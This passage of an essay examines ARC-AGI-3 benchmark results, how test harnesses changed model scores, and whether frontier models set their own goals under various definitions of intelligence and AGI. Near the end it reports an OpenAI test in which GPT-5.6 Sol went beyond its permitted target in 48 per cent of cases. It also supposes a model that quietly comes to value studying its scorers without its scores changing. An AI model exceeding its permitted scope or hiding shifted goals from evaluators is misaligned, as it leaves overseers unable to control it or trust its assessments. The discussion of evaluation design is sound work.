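The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, built a set of games on this idea and described them in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a square. Nobody explains what the keys do or how to win. A player might press a key, see a small shape move, steer it into a larger one and find that the level has ended. The games use no words, numbers or familiar symbols, so general knowledge helps very little.

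The score depends on how many actions the player takes. For each level, it is roughly

(human actions / AI actions)²

If a typical successful person needs 10 actions and the AI needs 20, the AI scores 25 per cent, and if it needs 100 it scores 1 per cent. Later levels count for more, so in a game with five levels, an agent that matches people on the first three and then gets stuck scores (1 + 2 + 3) / 15, or 40 per cent.

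The foundation says that humans can solve 100 per cent of the games, meaning that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it on their first attempt. For many games, six or more did. This doesn't mean that a single person could finish them all. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the foundation's records that the average tester scored 48 per cent.

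When the test came out in March 2026, the best model scored 0.37 per cent, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. The foundation then compared models with the second-best of the ten people. By April it was using a median player instead, and it listed Claude Opus 4.6 at 0.50 per cent. Scores on the games that the foundation keeps private have risen very fast since then:

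| Date | Model | Standard harness | Provider's own settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

The December figures come from Faisal's article, and the dates are when the scores were reported.

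### Why Astra has two scores

A harness is the software that connects a model to a test. With the standard harness, Astra could keep notes it chose from one move to the next, but not the hidden reasoning behind them. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the other harness, the Provider Adapter, keeps the reasoning and condenses the history when it no longer fits.

In July, OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol played worse and more slowly when the standard harness discarded its reasoning after every move. Sol had only a written record to go by, so it had to work out the position again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the record got too long. With both problems fixed, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and it wrote about a sixth as much text.

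Changing the harness raised Astra's score more than increasing its reasoning effort did. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7 per cent in the Provider Adapter with its reasoning effort set to "none", well above its best score in the standard harness. TNW also warns against comparing Astra's 99.9 per cent with Sol's 7.8, as many reports did, because the two scores came from different tests. The like-for-like comparison is Astra's 62.7 per cent with Sol's 7.8.

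A harness can also supply some of the reasoning. Zeng, Wang and colleagues, in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, had existing Claude models write each game's rules as a program and test the program against what happened. They report 99 per cent on the public games, though the foundation hasn't verified this. Their harness gives the model a method of investigating, whereas the Provider Adapter only lets it remember. Chollet makes a similar distinction. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he rejects harnesses made for the test but accepts general settings available to every customer, if the developers report the settings and the cost.

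So the higher score seems the better guide to what Astra can do, and the lower one is better for comparing companies.

### How much the scores say about learning

In the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels. ARC Prize had expected people to still use fewer actions than machines even after machines could finish the games, and it accepts that this was wrong.

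But the test measures only what a player does inside the game. Chollet's definition also considers the player's prior knowledge and experience, and OpenAI hasn't published how many similar games were in Astra's training. If it practised on a million of them, it is in the same position as Ana after her years of cards. The foundation thinks something like this happened with its two earlier tests, because one model used the tests' colour code without being told about it.

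There is some evidence of this kind about Claude Opus 5, whose developers could have seen the format before they trained it. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that the model improved much less on Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, than on ARC-AGI-3. On a puzzle with common rules, it stated the hidden rules before its first move, but on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than its predecessor. These results are consistent with training on the genre but don't prove it, and they aren't evidence about Astra.

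The early human advantage may not have come entirely from learning either. *DiG-bench* (2026) recreated some of the games as closely as possible in text, and in these versions people no longer took fewer steps than the models. Perhaps the models had trouble with the pictures.

Astra is also far less cost-efficient than people. Its best run cost about $19,000 for 55 games, or about $340 a game, while the foundation paid its testers about $13 for each game they tried, plus $5 if they finished it.

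### Inferring a goal and forming one

*ARC-AGI-3* lists goal-setting as one of four abilities the games test, and describes it as picking a target partly from the agent's "own intrinsic drive". ARC Prize also wrote that the games reward the ability to "set your own goals". If these descriptions were right, Astra's score would be strong evidence that it makes its own goals.

But every model gets a prompt that includes the sentence "Your goal is to win," and it has to find out what winning consists of. Suppose a family tells its cook to make their son's favorite birthday cake and then goes out. She looks through old photographs, sees lemon cake in four of them and bakes one. She has inferred a goal, which took some intelligence, but she hasn't formed one. She would have formed one if she had decided that she cared about reviving a forgotten kind of cake, whatever the boy preferred.

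The games can't reward a player for choosing her own goal. If she ignored the levels and arranged the coloured shapes in a pattern she liked, she would score zero. The foundation also left out the sessions of some paid testers who raced through the games without trying hard. It thinks they had misunderstood the payments, but the examiners didn't want to measure whatever goal these testers were pursuing.

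A player can sometimes win without inferring the goal. In a 2025 trial competition, the winning program scored 12.58 per cent by learning which actions would change the picture and trying as many of them as it could to find a winning combination.

*ARC Prize 2025* (2026) calls the ability "goal acquisition", which is a better name. ARC Prize now also describes it more modestly, as identifying target states when rewards are rare, and says the games have "closed-ended mechanics and goals".

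### Astra under five definitions

The neurobiologist Gilestro, in *The Mimicry Trap*, proposes three rules for anyone who denies that a machine is intelligent. They should name a test that someone could actually run, that would also count as evidence in a person or an animal, and that they won't replace once the machine passes it. The rules are just as useful for someone who thinks the machine is intelligent, and they are a good guide to filling in the last column here:

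| Intelligence is | What to measure | What is known about Astra | Verdict | What would change it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Achieving goals | Success at assigned goals in many settings | Wins unfamiliar games; solved five of 68 hard conjectures | Yes, to a high degree | Regular failure once tasks are long and messy |
| Breadth of competence | Range and level of cognitive skills | Strong in mathematics, physics and games | Probably yes | Ordinary mental tasks that most people can do and it can't |
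| Efficiency in learning | Skill gained for a given amount of knowledge and practice | Fewer actions than people in new games; training unknown | Yes within the games, otherwise open | Results on a new kind of game, with the training disclosed |
| Creating explanations | New explanations, and the choice of what to explain | Works out rules and finds proofs; people usually choose the problems | Not shown | Choosing a good problem unprompted, for reasons that investigators can check |
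| Keeping oneself going | Whether it maintains itself and acts on its own needs | People build, power and repair it | No | A version that has to maintain itself |

The first verdict depends on accepting goals that come from other people, as Sutton does. He might still object that what Astra learns during a game is stored in its notes, not its weights. Chen and his co-authors had already judged earlier models generally intelligent because of their breadth, so they could hardly exclude Astra. Gilestro adds that a verdict should be about a particular system. He says a network that has only learned to predict text has no goals of its own, but an agent with tools, memory and a planning loop comes closer to pursuing them. Most of the evidence about Astra concerns this kind of agent.

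The fourth verdict is the hardest. When Astra plays, it writes down compact rules for how a game works and uses them to plan. In one maze game with guards, where it could also write code, it wrote a program to find its way, then added others for fighting and for the moving patrols, and checked its predictions against what it saw. That is quite close to the guessing and criticism that Deutsch calls thinking, but he also asks that the thinker choose its problems. Requiring his quantum-gravity test, though, would break Gilestro's second rule, because hardly any human could pass.

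Under the last definition, no test result could qualify Astra as intelligent, even if it proved every conjecture on Bloom's list. Gilestro would see that as a warning sign, because the conclusion depends on what the system is, not what it does. A defender can reply that the claim is testable, since a machine that maintained itself would get a different verdict. That reply seems fair, but it means the definition describes something closer to life than to what most people mean by intelligence.

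### Where two definitions of AGI put goal-setting

People who assess AI professionally often use a framework for AGI rather than a definition of intelligence. One widely used framework, *Levels of AGI* (2023) by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, rates performance from "emerging", about as good as an unskilled person, through "competent", "expert" and "virtuoso" to "superhuman". A competent system does at least as well as the median skilled adult, and a virtuoso system outperforms 99 per cent of skilled adults. The framework rates autonomy separately, from a tool that a person fully controls, through a consultant that helps only when asked, to an agent that acts independently.

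An oracle could therefore be superhuman in performance and remain at the consultant level of autonomy. Morris and colleagues think that higher performance makes more autonomy possible, but that people can still choose to give a system less. At the middle level of autonomy, the person and the AI coordinate their goals and tasks, so the framework does include goal-setting. But the scale describes how people and machines share the work, so a fully autonomous agent could still pursue only one objective that its owner set at the start.

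*A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, draws instead on psychologists' research on human cognitive abilities. It measures whether a system matches a well-educated adult in ten areas, each worth 10 per cent, including knowledge, mathematics, reasoning, several kinds of memory, vision and speed. GPT-4 scored 27 per cent and GPT-5 scored 57, with zero for storing long-term memories. None of the ten areas is goal-setting. The closest item, a small part of reasoning, again requires the system to infer a goal, in this case an unstated rule for sorting cards, from being told whether it is right.

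Conner, who thought forming goals may be part of general intelligence, would say a system could score 100 per cent here and still lack something every adult has. Hendrycks and his co-authors could answer that intelligence tests for people don't measure goal formation either. They do describe systems that keep themselves running or conduct AI research independently, but give them separate names. Morris's framework is more useful for someone who wants to know what a system will do if left alone, because it has a second scale for autonomy.

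### Who directs the research

AI companies have a practical reason to ask who sets the goals, because they use their models to build the next ones. In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude "leads". By its count, the share rose from under 1 per cent in February to 26 per cent in August, with people still supervising. Anthropic disclosed that it used its own models to make the ratings.

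The same month, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had an "automated research intern", by which it means a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company adds that "people still set our research priorities".

Both claims are self-reported, and nobody outside the companies can check the underlying records. They also measure different things, since OpenAI describes a kind of task the system can do and Anthropic describes a share of the work. A rise to 26 per cent could come from better judgement, or from managers handing over more of the routine projects.

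Leading a piece of work is also different from deciding that someone should do it. More informative evidence would be how many projects Claude proposed that nobody had asked for, how many of those projects people approved, and how they turned out. Even if Claude did propose such projects, it would be choosing among tasks to serve Anthropic's aims, the third of the cook's four degrees.

### What each kind of definition can hide

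Suppose a government requires a security review for every intelligent system and defines intelligence as requiring desires. A company then builds an oracle that has no desires but can explain to anyone how to shut down a power grid. Under this definition, the oracle needs no review. The definition may be correct, but the oracle is still dangerous because people can use it to act on their own desires.

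The opposite mistake is to measure only competence. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test of whether a model facing a very hard or impossible task will go beyond the target it has permission to work on. GPT-5.6 Sol, without OpenAI's usual safeguards, did so 48 per cent of the time, and Astra did so in none of the cases. OpenAI designed and ran this test itself, and a zero on one test doesn't show how Astra behaves elsewhere. But scores for games or mathematics don't measure this behaviour at all. If the next model returned to 48 per cent while improving at mathematics, an assessment based only on competence would show only progress.

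Changes in final goals would be even harder to notice. A model that had come to value studying scorers for its own sake might get the same test scores as before, since that interest helps it do well.

### Reporting competence, creativity and goals separately

An assessor can avoid both mistakes by reporting separately on what a system can do, whether its work is new and valuable, and what part it has in setting its goals. Astra would do very well in the first report. The second would list its five Erdős conjectures, with the caveat that experts aren't yet sure how original the methods are. In the third, the assessor would report that Astra forms subgoals and infers goals from hints, but that there is no good public evidence of it revising a final goal. The third report would also include preference studies of language models, with a warning that the answers can change with the format of the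 question. Someone who thinks intelligence depends only on goal-setting could read just the third report, while an official worried about power grids could start with the first.

The objection is that the three may not be separable at high levels. Someone can give a model a conjecture to prove, but if the assignment is to advance mathematics, deciding what to prove is most of the job. The model's good or bad judgement about goals would then look like competence or incompetence. This problem arose even when someone else had set the question, with the research agents that gave up on a detector after six quick failures. ARC Prize may soon face it too. Faisal reports that the foundation plans to test in early 2027 whether systems can create genuinely new ideas, and it will be hard to design such a test without letting the system partly choose what to look for.

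I think this is right about the hardest tasks, but it's a reason to design the comparison more carefully rather than return to a single score. An assessor could give one copy of a model problems chosen by experts, let another copy choose its own from the same field, and have the same experts judge the results without knowing which copy produced them. Voyager's developers did something like this when they compared its choice of tasks with a random one. If the copy that chose its own problems did much worse, the model would be better at solving problems than at choosing them. If the two did equally well, the assessor would still want to know what the second copy had chosen to work on.
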